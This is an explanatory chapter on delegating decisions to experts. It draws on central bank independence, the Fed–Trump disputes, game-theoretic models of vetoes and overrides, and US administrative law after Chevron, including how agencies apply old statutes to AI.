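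The link between independence and inflation may also run the other way. A country whose citizens hate inflation will probably vote for low inflation and also protect its central bank. Adam Posen argued in 1993 that banks and other financial firms lobby for both low inflation and central bank independence. The political scientist Peter Hall credited centralised wage bargaining at least as much as the Bundesbank's independence for Germany's low inflation. With data on 16 countries, economists can't easily separate these explanations.

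The correlation also disappeared when economists added developing countries to the industrial ones and measured independence by central bank law. In this wider group, however, countries that replaced their central bank governors more often had higher inflation. This suggests that how governments treat their central bankers matters more than legal independence.

Later researchers have much more data on central bank law. Davide Romelli's index, updated in 2024, covers 155 countries from 1923 to 2023. He finds that governments have tended to strengthen the legal independence of their central banks since 2016, contrary to the view that the 2008 financial crisis ended the trend. But an index of statutes doesn't measure informal pressure, such as a president's threats against a central bank governor.

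Carola Binder searched reports on central banks around the world and found that, on average, about 10% of the banks faced political pressure at any one time. Pressure was associated with higher and more persistent inflation. This correlation doesn't show that pressure causes inflation, since politicians may press hardest when the economy is already in trouble.

To estimate the causal effect of political pressure on the US Federal Reserve, Thomas Drechsel collected records of personal contacts between presidents and Fed officials from 1933 to 2016. He used Richard Nixon's pressure on the Fed's chair, Arthur Burns, to identify which contacts amounted to pressure. He estimates that half as much pressure as Nixon's, kept up for six months, eventually raises prices by roughly 7% or 8% without raising output. That fits the model, in which expected inflation doesn't raise output. But the estimate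 relies heavily on one president and one chair.

Even a successful central bank can change how the rest of the government behaves. Greek inflation had averaged more than 10% for two decades before the country joined the euro and handed monetary policy to the European Central Bank. Inflation then fell sharply, interest rates fell too, and the Greek government built up a large debt by borrowing at the lower rates. A legislature that delegates one decision should therefore consider what it will be tempted to do with the decisions it still controls.

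### The dispute over the Federal Reserve

The US Congress gave the Federal Reserve's seven governors staggered 14-year terms and allowed the president to remove them only "for cause". In August 2025, Donald Trump became the first president in the Fed's 111-year history to try to fire a governor, Lisa Cook. He cited an allegation that she had committed mortgage fraud in 2021, before she joined the board. Cook denies it and says Trump wants to force the Fed to lower interest rates.

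In *Trump v. Cook*, decided on 29 June 2026, five of the nine Supreme Court justices allowed Cook to stay in office while her case continues. They held that courts can review a president's reasons for removing a governor, that a "cause" has to be substantial, and that before removing a governor the president must give them notice of the evidence and a chance to respond. They also held that the protection is constitutional. On the same day, the Court allowed presidents to dismiss the heads of most other independent agencies at will.

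Chief Justice John Roberts justified the Fed's independence much as Rogoff did. He wrote that the Continental Congress had printed so much money to pay for the Revolutionary War that its currency was almost worthless, and that it realised "it would have to tie its own hands" by giving the power to create money to a bank. He added that the Fed has to appear independent as well as be independent, which also follows from the model because wage setters respond to what they expect the bank to do.

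Roberts also worried that a governor who could lose her job over any past misstep would vote with that risk in mind. In Rogoff's terms, the threat would move the weight she puts on output closer to the president's, even if he never fired her.

The justices did not decide whether Trump had good cause. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who was in the majority, wrote separately to stress this, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). The dissenters disagreed with one another about the Fed's status. Justice Clarence Thomas thought almost any stated reason could count as a cause, while Justice Amy Coney Barrett thought the Court should have left the constitutional question for another case.

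Trump tried again to remove Cook in August. Semafor's *Trump takes his second swing at Fed’s Cook* (2026) reports that the White House gave her three weeks to answer the allegations, citing the Court's requirement of notice and an opportunity to respond. The White House later set up a committee of three Trump appointees to hold a hearing and recommend whether there is cause to fire her. According to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026), Cook declined in November to take part, and her lawyer called the committee a façade for a decision already made. The administration has threatened to hold the hearing without her, and Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won’t Attend ‘Unfair Hearing’ in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance* (2026) gives the date as 14 December. If Trump then fires her, she can go back to court, and judges may have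 to decide what counts as cause.

Trump has also used appointments, nominating Kevin Warsh, who had called for lower interest rates, to replace Jerome Powell as the Fed's chair. Warsh took over on 22 May 2026. In June, however, the Fed's rate-setting committee voted 12–0 against a cut. It kept its main rate at 3.5% to 3.75%, while Trump had called for "1% and maybe lower" (Levin, 2026, *Warsh just passed his first independence test at the Fed*). On 1 July, Warsh told other central bankers that the Fed would remain independent and bring inflation down (Rugaber, 2026, *Federal Reserve Chair Warsh emphasizes political independence, signals focus on inflation*).

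This is only weak evidence that the Fed can resist pressure. Inflation had reached 4.2% in May, a three-year high, partly because the war with Iran had raised petrol prices. Even a chair who wanted to please the president would have found a large interest-rate cut hard to defend. A better test would come when inflation is near its target and the president wants a boom before an election.

Replacing Cook wouldn't have changed a 12–0 vote, but it could still raise expected inflation if businesses and households concluded that a president can remove any governor after a brief hearing. When predicting inflation, they would then give less weight to what the current governors want and more to what the president wants.

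## Choosing which vetoes, overrides and duties to keep

Most governments keep some means of stopping an agency they have empowered. But if a regulator can replace the institute's decision with any level it likes, that decision becomes only advice, and at a bias of 0.1 the regulator's average loss rises from 0.0100 to at least 0.0308. Narrower powers do less damage, and some help.

### How a veto changes what the institute proposes

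A veto lets the regulator reject a proposal but not amend it. After a rejection, a *default* takes effect, which could be the existing rules or a level named in the statute. Lubensky and Schmidbauer (2016), in *Equilibrium Informativeness in Veto-Based Delegation*, worked out the most informative equilibrium for every default in the uniform-quadratic case. With a bias of 0.1 and a default of 0.5, the institute proposes the following:

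| Right level | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | The right level plus 0.1 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Above 0.8 | The right level plus 0.1 |

When the right level is far from the default of 0.5, the institute gets the level it wants. If the right level is 0.3, it proposes 0.4, and the regulator accepts because 0.5 would be even further off. This stops working near the default. If the institute finds that the right level is 0.55, it wants 0.65, but a regulator that could infer 0.55 from this proposal would veto it, since 0.5 is closer. So the institute proposes 0.7 whenever the right level is between 0.5 and 0.7. The right level averages 0.6 in these cases, so the regulator is just willing to accept.

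The regulator never uses its veto here, but the threat makes the proposals vaguer, and its average loss is 0.0113 instead of 0.0100. (In a less informative equilibrium, the institute proposes 0.9 for every level above 0.7, and the regulator does exactly as well as under full delegation.) Other defaults give different results:

| Default | Regulator's average loss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0107 |
| 0.5 | 0.0113 |
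| 0.9 | 0.0087 |
| 1 | 0.0093 |
| No veto | 0.0100 |

Taking the default as given, Dessein found that a veto usually hurts the principal unless the conflict is extreme. Mylovanov (2004), in *Veto-Based Delegation*, restates the result for the uniform case, where full delegation is better if the bias is at most a third of the distance from the default to 1. With a default of 0.5, full delegation is better for any bias up to 1/6. Above this limit, the veto is better if the principal doesn't mind large misses too much. Dessein relied on the most informative veto equilibrium then known, and Lubensky and Schmidbauer have since proved that none is more informative.

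Marino (2007), in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*, reached the opposite conclusion. In his model, a veto is better than delegation at any feasible bias if it deters the expert from going ahead with poor projects and such projects are common enough. He gives the example of school districts in Oregon and New York, which must put their spending proposals to the voters.

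Lubensky and Schmidbauer trace the disagreement to the distribution of the state (the right level). Whatever the default, a veto can be better if the right level usually lies just below the default. Suppose the default is 0.5 and the right level is nearly always between 0.4 and 0.5. The institute would like to go up to 0.1 above the default, but under a veto it has to settle for 0.5, which cuts its average overshoot from 0.1 to 0.05.

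### Choosing the default

A veto does much less harm to a principal that can choose the default. Mylovanov proves that if the expert is always biased in the same direction, a veto with the right default can reproduce the outcome of any menu of permitted decisions, including the best menu. With a bias of 0.1, the right default is 0.9, which gives the same result as a cap at 0.9.

This default works because the regulator never wants to use it against a proposal below 0.9. If the institute proposes 0.7, the regulator infers that the right level is 0.6 and would like to set that, but its only alternative is 0.9, which is worse. If the institute proposes more than 0.9, the regulator can assume that the right level is 0.9 and reject the proposal. A regulator that worries about excessive strictness should therefore choose a strict default, even though this seems perverse. The smaller the bias, the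 stricter the default has to be.

The regulator must also have only one fallback. If it could impose 0.5 as well as 0.9, it would overrule every proposal between 0.5 and 0.7, because 0.5 would be closer to the level it inferred. The institute would anticipate this and stop making those proposals honestly.

Mylovanov's result can fail if the expert leans upwards in low states and downwards in high ones, as an institute that dislikes extremes does. A veto also allows several equilibria, though Lubensky and Schmidbauer find that at a default of 0.9 both sides prefer the one that matches the cap. The advantage of a veto is that the principal has to specify only one decision in advance, whereas with a menu it has to describe all the permitted ones.

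So far, the institute has known what the regulator would reject. Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden (2021), in *Delegation in Veto Bargaining*, study a proposer who doesn't know this. Suppose the default is 0, the institute wants 1 whatever the facts, and a minister with a veto wants 0.3. If the institute knows the minister's preference, it can propose just under 0.6, and she will accept although she gains almost nothing. If it doesn't know, it risks a veto by asking for too much. When the minister is more likely to prefer lower levels than higher ones, the institute does best to let her choose any level from 0 to 1.

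In other cases, the institute offers a range with a floor, and it raises the floor when the minister is more likely to be sympathetic. This reverses the ally principle, because the institute gives the minister a choice in order to avoid a veto rather than to use her knowledge. A minister who announces exactly what she would veto may therefore get worse offers.

A veto can even help a principal get information from an expert who always wants more aggressive action, if the principal commits in advance to how often to veto. In *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation*, Hu and Lei describe a policymaker who can choose a mild policy, an aggressive one or neither. Each policy suits one of two equally likely situations. She gains 1 from the suitable policy, loses 3 from the wrong one and gets 0 if she chooses neither. In both situations, her adviser values the aggressive policy at 2, the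 mild one at 1 and having neither at 0.

If the decision-maker always approves the mild policy and vetoes the aggressive one half the time, the adviser expects a payoff of 1 from either proposal and has no reason to lie. She then gains 0.75 on average, compared with nothing if she ignores him. But she has to veto half of the aggressive proposals even though she knows they are right.

### Ruling out decisions but keeping the last word

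Some principals can rule out certain decisions in advance but can't promise to follow the expert's advice on the rest. *Optimal Limited Authority for Principal* (Kolotilin, Li and Li, 2013) gives the example of a university that must either grant tenure or dismiss a lecturer at the end of a trial period. The university can still reject the department's recommendation, but it has given up intermediate options such as higher pay without tenure.

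With a bias of 0.1, the regulator should keep only five levels: 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The institute recommends 0.5 when the right level is between 0.3 and 0.5. The regulator would then like to set 0.4, but it has ruled that level out, and 0.3 is no closer to 0.4 than 0.5 is, so it follows the recommendation. Its average loss is 0.0113, which is almost as small as under full delegation and far smaller than if it asked for advice with every level open.

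This arrangement is especially useful at larger biases. At a bias of 0.3, the regulator should keep two levels, 0.34 and 0.66, which gives it a loss of 0.0577, compared with 0.0900 under full delegation. The best cap lowers the loss to 0.0540, but it requires the regulator to leave the institute's choices alone. Kolotilin and colleagues find that limiting the options is always better than asking for informative advice without limits. With squared losses, limiting the options is also better than full delegation whenever the bias is above about 0.197. Keeping more levels doesn't always help, because the regulator is tempted to overrule the institute when the levels are close together.

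### Overrides that are costly to use

Susanne Lohmann studied a different compromise in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992). A legislature appoints a conservative central banker, as in Rogoff's model, but can overrule him at some loss to itself. After a small shock, the banker sets the policy he prefers, because the legislature would lose more than it gained by overruling him. After a large shock, he moves policy just far enough towards the legislature's wishes that it never overrules him.

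The table applies this idea to the earlier inflation example. The banker cares only about inflation, and shocks are equally likely to take any value between about −3.5 and 3.5. The cost of overruling is in the same units as society's loss.

| Cost of overruling | How often the banker gives way | Average excess inflation | Society's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Always | 2.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 59% of the time | 0.6 | 6.7 |
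| 8 | 22% of the time | 0.1 | 7.6 |
| Too high to use | Never | 0 | 8.0 |

If the legislature can override the central banker without penalty, it is back in charge, and wage setters expect high inflation again. Making an override impossible leaves the economy without help after a severe shock. With an override penalty of 8, the banker gives in to the legislature only when a shock would cut output by more than about 1.9%.

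The United Kingdom has an override of this kind. Under section 19 of the Bank of England Act 1998, the Treasury can issue an order directing the Bank on monetary policy if the public interest and "extreme economic circumstances" require it. It must first consult the Bank's governor and then lay the order before Parliament. The order lapses after 28 days unless both Houses approve it, and after three months in any case. In the Act's first 25 years, which included the 2008 financial crisis and the Covid-19 pandemic, the Treasury never used this power.

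An unused override doesn't prove that an expert is independent, however. The Bank of England Act 1946 gave the Treasury a power of direction with far fewer conditions, and the Treasury never formally used that one either. Yet chancellors decided interest rates until 1997, because the Bank had no reason to resist a government that could overrule it so easily. A designer should therefore look at what the principal would have to do or accept to use an override, such as publishing an order, winning a parliamentary vote or having the override expire early.

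### Promises not to interfere

Inside an organisation, there may be no statute to stop the principal from interfering. *Informal Authority in Organizations* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1999) assumes that a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision. Delegation is then only a promise, which the boss keeps if breaking it would damage a valuable relationship.

Suppose the regulator promises to accept the institute's decisions, and both know that the institute will merely give advice after a single breach. With a bias of 0.1, reversing one decision saves the regulator 0.01. Afterwards it loses about 0.0208 more on every later decision, the difference between asking and delegating. If it values each decision at a fraction δ of the one before, it keeps its promise as long as

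0.01 ≤ 0.0208 × δ/(1 − δ)

This requires δ to be at least 0.32. At a bias of 0.2, δ must be at least 0.66, because a reversal saves the regulator four times as much while the advantage of delegating over asking is still about 0.0208. A minister who expects to leave office within months may not care enough about later decisions to keep even the first promise.

*Relational delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2007) finds the best arrangements when one long-lived principal deals with a series of short-lived experts. If the bias is small, the principal should let each expert make any decision below a threshold, as with the cap in the standard model. What Alonso and Matouschek call "outsourcing" the decision can be best only if the principal is impatient enough.

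A principal can also use a revocable grant to learn whom to trust. In *Transferable control*, Aghion, Dewatripont and Rey (2003) note that a French president can't commit to keeping a prime minister, but is unlikely to dismiss one right after appointing them. In their model, the principal hands over an early decision and watches how the expert uses it. A disloyal expert misuses it, because he gains more from that than from seeing the project continue, and the principal stops the project before the larger losses occur. A regulator could start by delegating a test protocol whose failure would do little harm.

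Whoever holds the override must also be willing not to use it. Dessein and Holden (2021), in *Organizations with Power-Hungry Agents*, consider managers who enjoy making decisions and so keep control of them even when they have no useful information. The problem tends to be worst at the top. In one example, a university president decides whether to let a dean choose a new professor. The president knows that an uninformed dean will pass the choice to a head of division whose aims are even further from the president's. The president is therefore more reluctant to delegate than the dean, and it can be better to leave the president out. By the same reasoning, a power to overrule a technical institute may be safer with a department that knows the subject than with a head of government.

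### Duties to explain, publish, report and submit to review

Legislatures usually want experts to account for their decisions, even if the legislature can't reverse them. This duty leaves delegation intact as long as nobody can use it to replace the expert's decision with the one the principal prefers.

| Duty | Preserves delegation if | Undoes delegation if |
|---|---|---|
| Giving reasons | The institute explains a decision that already stands | The decision takes effect only once the regulator agrees with the reasons |
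| Publishing evidence | Outsiders can check the tests and expose errors | The regulator can use the evidence to reset the level |
| Reporting | The reports cover past decisions | The regulator sees drafts and can demand changes |
| Submitting to review | The reviewer checks procedure and legal limits | The reviewer asks which level the regulator would have chosen |

The Bank of England's duty to give reasons fits the first column. If inflation is more than one percentage point above or below its target, the governor must write to the chancellor to explain why and say what the Bank is doing about it. The chancellor replies publicly but can't use the reply to change the interest rate. Governors have written many such letters since the first in 2007.

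Publishing evidence exposes mistakes, and it also removes the regulator's need to delegate if the published tests settle the right level. But if the decision still depends on the institute's judgement, the regulator would bring back the institute's incentive to exaggerate by taking the decision back.

Review works similarly. A court that checks only whether the institute followed the required procedure leaves the choice of level to the institute. A tribunal that decides the whole question again becomes the new decision-maker, and the institute becomes one of its advisers. An intermediate standard, under which the reviewer overturns only decisions far outside what the evidence supports, can stop gross abuses without correcting a bias of 0.1.

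Reporting duties need the most care because their effect depends on what else the recipient controls. An annual report does no harm to delegation if the committee receiving it can only ask questions. But if the committee also sets the institute's budget every year, it can punish a decision it dislikes without issuing an order or voting on the decision. The institute will then give way as readily as the Bank did before 1997. A legislature that wants both reports and independence could fix the budget for several years at a time, or have separate committees receive the reports and set the budget.

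## Making the grant hold in law: US agencies after Chevron

A court reviewing an agency's decisions must work out what the legislature told the agency to decide, and statutes rarely settle this completely. For forty years, American judges usually let agencies fill the gaps in the statutes they administered. In 2024 the Supreme Court gave that task to judges, and in 2026 it let presidents dismiss the heads of most independent agencies. Congress can still delegate decisions to experts, but it has to word the grant more carefully and has less control over whose preferences the experts follow.

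### When silence counted as delegation

The older rule comes from *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984). Under the Clean Air Act, companies needed a permit to build or modify a "stationary source" of air pollution. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) treated a whole plant as one source, so a company could add a dirtier machine without a permit if it offset the added pollution elsewhere in the plant. Environmental groups thought each machine should count separately, and Congress hadn't settled the question.

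The Supreme Court upheld the EPA's reading and set out two steps for such cases. A court first used the ordinary tools of legal interpretation to find out whether Congress had answered the precise question. If Congress had, its answer was final. If not, the court then accepted the agency's reading as long as it was reasonable, even if the judges would have read the statute differently.

The second step was a form of limited delegation. The court decided which readings were reasonable, and the agency chose freely among them. The justices later explained that when Congress left a gap in a statute that an agency administered, courts presumed that it meant the agency to fill the gap, unless Congress had provided otherwise.

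The outcome depended heavily on which Chevron step decided the case. The law professors Kent Barnett and Christopher Walker studied 1,558 agency interpretations that federal appeals courts reviewed between 2003 and 2013.

| How the court reviewed the agency's reading | Agency's win rate |
|---|---|
| Chevron, settled at the first step | 39% |
| Chevron, settled at the second step | 94% |
| No Chevron, but some weight for the agency's view | 56% |
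| No deference | 39% |

The gap between the two steps overstates the effect of deference, because judges who disliked an agency's reading could rule that the statute was clear and stop at the first step.

### From deciding to advising

The US Supreme Court case *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) arose from a federal agency's rule that required some herring boats to carry observers and pay for them, at an estimated cost of up to $710 a day. Congress had authorised the observers but had not specified who should pay for them on these boats. Lower courts upheld the rule, relying on Chevron or its framework.

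Six of the nine justices overruled Chevron, relying on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which requires the reviewing court to "decide all relevant questions of law". In their view, every statute has a best meaning that judges must find for themselves, and a reading that "is not the best" is "not permissible". They also rejected Chevron's presumption that Congress wants the agency to decide whenever a statute leaves a gap, because Congress may have overlooked the question or failed to agree on an answer.

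The agency can still try to persuade the judges. Under *Skidmore v. Swift* (1944), which the majority reaffirmed, the weight they give an agency's view depends on how thorough, well reasoned and consistent it is. Agencies therefore now advise the courts on what statutes mean instead of deciding it themselves.

This advice should be more informative than cheap talk, because judges can check a legal argument and the other side's lawyers will look for its weaknesses. The emphasis on consistency also gives agencies a reason to be candid, since judges will be less willing to believe an agency that changes its reading to suit the case at hand. This loss of credibility works a little like the lying costs in Kartik's model.

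Congress can also still make the agency the decision-maker. The Supreme Court gave examples of how it has done so:

- It can tell the agency to define a term. Companies must notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of any defect that could create a "substantial safety hazard", as the commission defines that phrase in its regulations.
- It can let the agency fill in the details of a scheme.
- It can use a flexible word. The EPA regulates certain emissions from power plants if it finds this "appropriate and necessary".

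In such cases the judges determine the boundaries of the grant and check that the agency reasoned properly within them. The delegation set survives, but a court has to find it in the statute's text and can no longer infer it from a gap there. Earlier rulings that upheld particular regulations under Chevron also stand, unless a court finds a special reason to overrule them.

### Judges or agencies?

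In her dissent in *Loper Bright*, Justice Elena Kagan gave examples of the questions that judges would now have to answer. The Food and Drug Administration regulates proteins as biological products, so someone has to decide when a chain of amino acids is a protein. Wildlife officials protect "distinct" populations, which requires deciding whether the grey squirrels of Washington State are distinct from other grey squirrels. Kagan thought scientists would do this better than judges. She also asked, "What rules are going to constrain the development of A.I.?" and predicted that courts would play a commanding role in answering that.

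The majority replied that judges deciding technical questions hear from the agency, its opponents and outside groups, all of whom know the subject. This argument resembles the one for consulting two experts with opposite biases, and it has the same weakness when the science is uncertain and honest findings differ.

Kagan's second argument is that Congress wants courts to defer to agencies. Congress wrote or renewed hundreds of statutes while Chevron was in force, and in any of them it could have told courts not to defer. She knew of only two in which it did. She also cited Abbe Gluck and Lisa Bressman's survey of 137 congressional staff, which gives her some support. About 82% of the staff knew Chevron by name, and nearly all said that drafters mean agencies to settle the details of implementation, but only 28% said the same of major policy questions.

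The case for letting judges decide is strongest when the dispute is about how much power the agency has. An institute that could set its own cap would not set one, because a cap can only stop it from getting what it wants. Yet since 2013 courts had deferred to agencies even on the limits of the agencies' own authority. The majority called such disputes perhaps the least appropriate occasion for deference.

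The majority also worried that agencies could keep changing the law by reinterpreting statutes. In practice, agencies seldom reversed interpretations that the appeals court in Washington, DC, had upheld under Chevron. But the worry is harder to dismiss now that presidents have more control over the agencies.

Judges have preferences too. Bloomberg Law's *Growing Judicial Polarization Complicates NLRB's Court Tests* (2026) found that the National Labor Relations Board had won 81% of appeals against it since March 2021 when Democratic appointees controlled the panel, and 70% when Republican appointees did. Kagan cited research by Barnett, Walker and Christina Boyd finding that Chevron had reduced this kind of partisan difference. Taking a question away from a biased agency may therefore give it to a judge who is also biased and knows less about the subject.

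A sensible division would let judges set the limits of an agency's power and let agencies make technical choices within those limits. *Chevron* came close to this, except when judges deferred to agencies on the limits. *Loper Bright* allows the same division, but only where Congress has written it into the statute.

### Facts, predictions and very large powers

Agencies keep much more freedom on facts and policy. The leading recent example is *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, which the Supreme Court decided in May 2025. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry oil out of a remote part of Utah, after a 3,600-page study of its environmental effects. An appeals court blocked the project because the board hadn't looked closely enough at the extra drilling and refining the railway would encourage.

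The justices reversed that ruling without dissent. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) explains that agencies now receive "substantial deference" on the scope and content of such studies. The law firm Fredrikson adds that this deference covers scientific judgements and predictions, on which judges should be "most deferential".

Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Seven County v. Eagle County* (2025) treats the Supreme Court case of that name as a guide to how the Court will divide decisions between judges and agencies. Judges decide for themselves what a statute means. If the statute gives the agency discretion, they ask only whether the agency used it in an "arbitrary" or "capricious" way.

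That test still has some force. In 1983 the Supreme Court rejected the Reagan administration's decision to drop a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars, because officials had not considered requiring airbags alone. The justices sent the choice of a safety standard back to the agency, which had to consider that option and explain its decision.

Glicksman (2025), in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, distrusts the Court's sudden enthusiasm for deference. He notes that the same justices have been hostile to agencies in other cases, and that the Court has always read the law requiring environmental studies narrowly. If the justices defer mainly when they like the result, an agency can't count on deference when it wants to impose a costly rule.

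The line between law and fact is also hard to draw. Kagan's dissent cites a 1944 case about whether newspaper sellers were "employees". A judge could treat that as a question about the meaning of the word or about the sellers' work. Similarly, if a statute banned AI models that pose an "unreasonable risk", an agency would defend its finding that a model was too risky as a scientific judgement, while the developer would challenge it as a misreading of "unreasonable".

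Under the *major questions doctrine*, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress, not just the best argument, before it can use a power of vast economic or political significance. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the US Supreme Court considered whether a 1977 law that lets the president "regulate" imports in an emergency authorised President Trump's tariffs on nearly every country. Six justices held that it didn't, but only three of them relied on the doctrine. The other three thought ordinary interpretation was enough.

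Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, concludes from the opinions that most justices need more than an issue's significance to apply the major questions doctrine. The three who applied it in the tariff case also stressed that no president had used the statute to impose tariffs in half a century. A first attempt to ban the release of AI models under an old statute would also lack precedent.

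Congress can still grant wide powers if it does so clearly. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), opponents of a telephone subsidy argued that Congress had unconstitutionally given away its power to tax. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) decides how much phone companies must contribute, and the statute sets no maximum. Six justices upheld the scheme. Congress didn't have to set a numerical cap, because it had supplied an "intelligible principle", a standard that guides the agency and lets courts check it. The contributions had to be "sufficient" to support certain services, so the FCC couldn't raise much more or much less than those services needed.

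### How often agencies have won since 2024

The Center for Progressive Reform's *The Dawn of the Loper Bright Era* reports that courts accepted the agency's reading of its statute in 57% of the cases it evaluated from the first fourteen months under Loper Bright, compared with about 70% under Chevron. The 57% is close to the 56% that Barnett and Walker found in earlier cases where judges gave the agency's view some weight, which is roughly what one would expect if agencies have become advisers.

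The comparison is rough because the ruling probably changed which cases reached the courts. Agencies may have written more cautious rules, and opponents may have brought weaker cases because their chances had improved. Both would raise the agencies' win rate and hide part of the ruling's effect. Also, over about 24 years and four administrations, nearly four-fifths of major federal rules did not end up in court.

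In January 2026 a Justice Department lawyer said that appeals courts had mostly upheld agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes (Lucero 2026, *Courts Back Agencies Despite Loper Bright Ruling, DOJ Says*). That is compatible with a rate of 57%. The Center for Progressive Reform, which favours stronger regulation, also found that judges apply *Loper Bright* in very different ways.

Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026) describes the same fall in the win rate as a welcome sign that judges are correcting agencies that overstepped their powers. The win rate can't settle this dispute, because it shows only how often judges and agencies disagreed, not which of them had read the statute correctly.

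### Experts who answer to the president

In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six justices of the US Supreme Court held that officials who use executive power must be removable by the president at will. The case concerned the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), whose five members served seven-year terms. Since 1914 the president had been able to remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 Trump fired two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because keeping them was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The justices upheld the dismissals and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 case that had allowed Congress to protect commissioners from dismissal.

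According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the president can probably now remove the members of dozens of commissions at will. The dissent's list includes the bodies that regulate nuclear power, energy markets and dangerous consumer goods.

The justices disagreed about how much expertise this would put at risk. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that independence from the president does not lead to "a promised land of technocratic governance", because it often makes an agency more obedient to Congress instead. Justice Neil Gorsuch pointed out that William Humphrey, the commissioner in the 1935 case, was a former congressman with ties to the timber industry and no obvious technical qualifications. Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in dissent that businesses and citizens had planned on some decisions resting on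 expertise and law, not only on political favour.

The ruling moves the preferences of whoever decides closer to the president's, though the agency's scientists know as much as before. When Congress writes a statute, it can't know who will be president in ten years. Suppose, in the uniform-quadratic case, that half of all future presidents will choose agency heads who want safeguards 0.3 stricter than Congress does, and the other half will choose heads who want them 0.3 more lenient. A bias of this size in either direction makes full delegation worse than fixing the level at 0.5. Because Congress can't predict the direction, it needs limits at both ends, and the best are a cap of 0.7, as before, and a matching floor of 0.3.

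*Slaughter* leaves more room for experts who don't decide anything. The majority said that an agency with no executive power need not answer to the president in this way, and it cited an earlier case that distinguished powers "of an investigative and informative nature" from the power to enforce the law. Congress can probably still protect the head of a body that only studies and reports. If the body writes binding rules or penalises companies, the president must be able to remove its head, unless an exception applies, such as the one for the Federal Reserve. It is unclear how far a protected body could go in forcing companies to submit to tests.

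According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress could also still require a commission to have a minimum number of members before it acts, or require more than a bare majority for important votes. If four of five members had to agree and the president dismissed the two from the opposing party, the remaining three couldn't pass anything that needed four votes. The president could block the commission's work but couldn't direct it alone, although the public would lose the benefit of any rules the commission might have made.

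Congress will find it hard to take back powers it granted when it expected commissioners to be independent, a problem Gorsuch describes as a "ratchet effect". A simple majority in each chamber can grant a power if the president signs the bill, but the president can veto a repeal, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Commitment helps a principal that knows its expert's bias, but it is much less attractive when each election can change that bias.

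### When legislatures choose to delegate

In *Delegating Powers* (1999), David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran studied 257 major laws that Congress passed between 1947 and 1992. They measured how many of each law's provisions gave authority to the executive, then reduced that figure to allow for limits such as deadlines, hearings and reporting duties. Congress gave the executive less discretion when the president's party didn't control both chambers, as the ally principle predicts. It gave more discretion on complex subjects, where it had more to gain from expertise.

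Epstein and O'Halloran also found that a Congress facing a president from the other party was more likely to give powers to independent bodies than to departments the president controls. *Slaughter* removes much of the reason to do so. If the pattern holds, such a Congress will now either write more detailed statutes or delegate less.

Legislators need time and staff to write detailed statutes. In *Deliberate Discretion?* (2002), John Huber and Charles Shipan measured how tightly a statute binds the executive by its length. They compared laws on health care for the poor across US states, and labour laws across parliamentary democracies. State legislatures that disagreed with their governors wrote longer laws, but mainly where legislators had the resources to do so. Length is a crude measure, since a long law can also create new powers, but Huber and Shipan checked that the extra words mostly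 set out policy.

That finding suggests that the change of default in *Loper Bright* will matter in practice, even though Congress can always write an express grant. A busy legislature will often leave gaps by accident, and judges now fill the gaps that *Chevron* left to agencies.

### Old statutes and new AI questions

Congress has not yet given any agency general authority over advanced AI models, so agencies have relied on the wording of older laws.

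| Term in the statute | How the agency applied it to AI | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| "Artificial or prerecorded voice" (telephone law of 1991) | The FCC ruled in February 2024 that it covers cloned voices | In June 2025 the Supreme Court held that trial courts need not follow the FCC's readings of this law |
| "Device" (food and drug law) | The FDA reviews software that helps to diagnose disease | In March 2025 a federal judge in Texas struck down an FDA rule that treated laboratories' own tests as devices |
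| "Unfair or deceptive" practices (FTC Act) | In 2024 the FTC acted against Rytr, whose AI tool could write fake customer reviews | In December 2025 the FTC, under new leadership, cancelled its order |
| "Author" (copyright law) | The Copyright Office refused to register a picture that its owner said an AI system had made alone | An appeals court agreed in March 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026 |

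The FCC's reading of "artificial" will probably survive. A cloned voice is artificial in the everyday sense of the word, so a judge who interprets the law independently should reach the same answer. Under *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson*, a 2025 ruling on whether a ban on unwanted faxes covers those that arrive online, trial judges must respect the view in the FCC's AI ruling but can reject it. *Loper Bright* has the same effect on agencies generally.

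The word "device" fits less well. The Texas judge thought that Congress had meant physical products, and that a laboratory's test was a professional service. The developer of a diagnostic program might try a similar argument, but would have a harder case than the laboratories did. In 2016 Congress exempted certain kinds of medical software from the definition, which implies that other kinds fall within it.

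The Rytr case illustrates a different risk, that new commissioners can drop what their predecessors began. They can do this without any change in the law because "unfair" is broad enough to cover many uses of AI, which gives the FTC plenty of discretion.

In the copyright case, the judges agreed with the agency but worked out the answer from the statute. For example, the statute normally makes copyright last for the author's life plus 70 years, and a machine has no lifespan in that sense.

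Courts rarely get to review how agencies use some of their powers over AI. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export controls from the usual judicial review of agency decisions. The Commerce Department has used these controls to restrict sales of advanced AI chips. In January 2025 it also issued a rule covering the weights of some advanced models (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), but a new administration abandoned the rule in May. The exemption limits challenges in court, but a new president can still reverse the agency's decisions.

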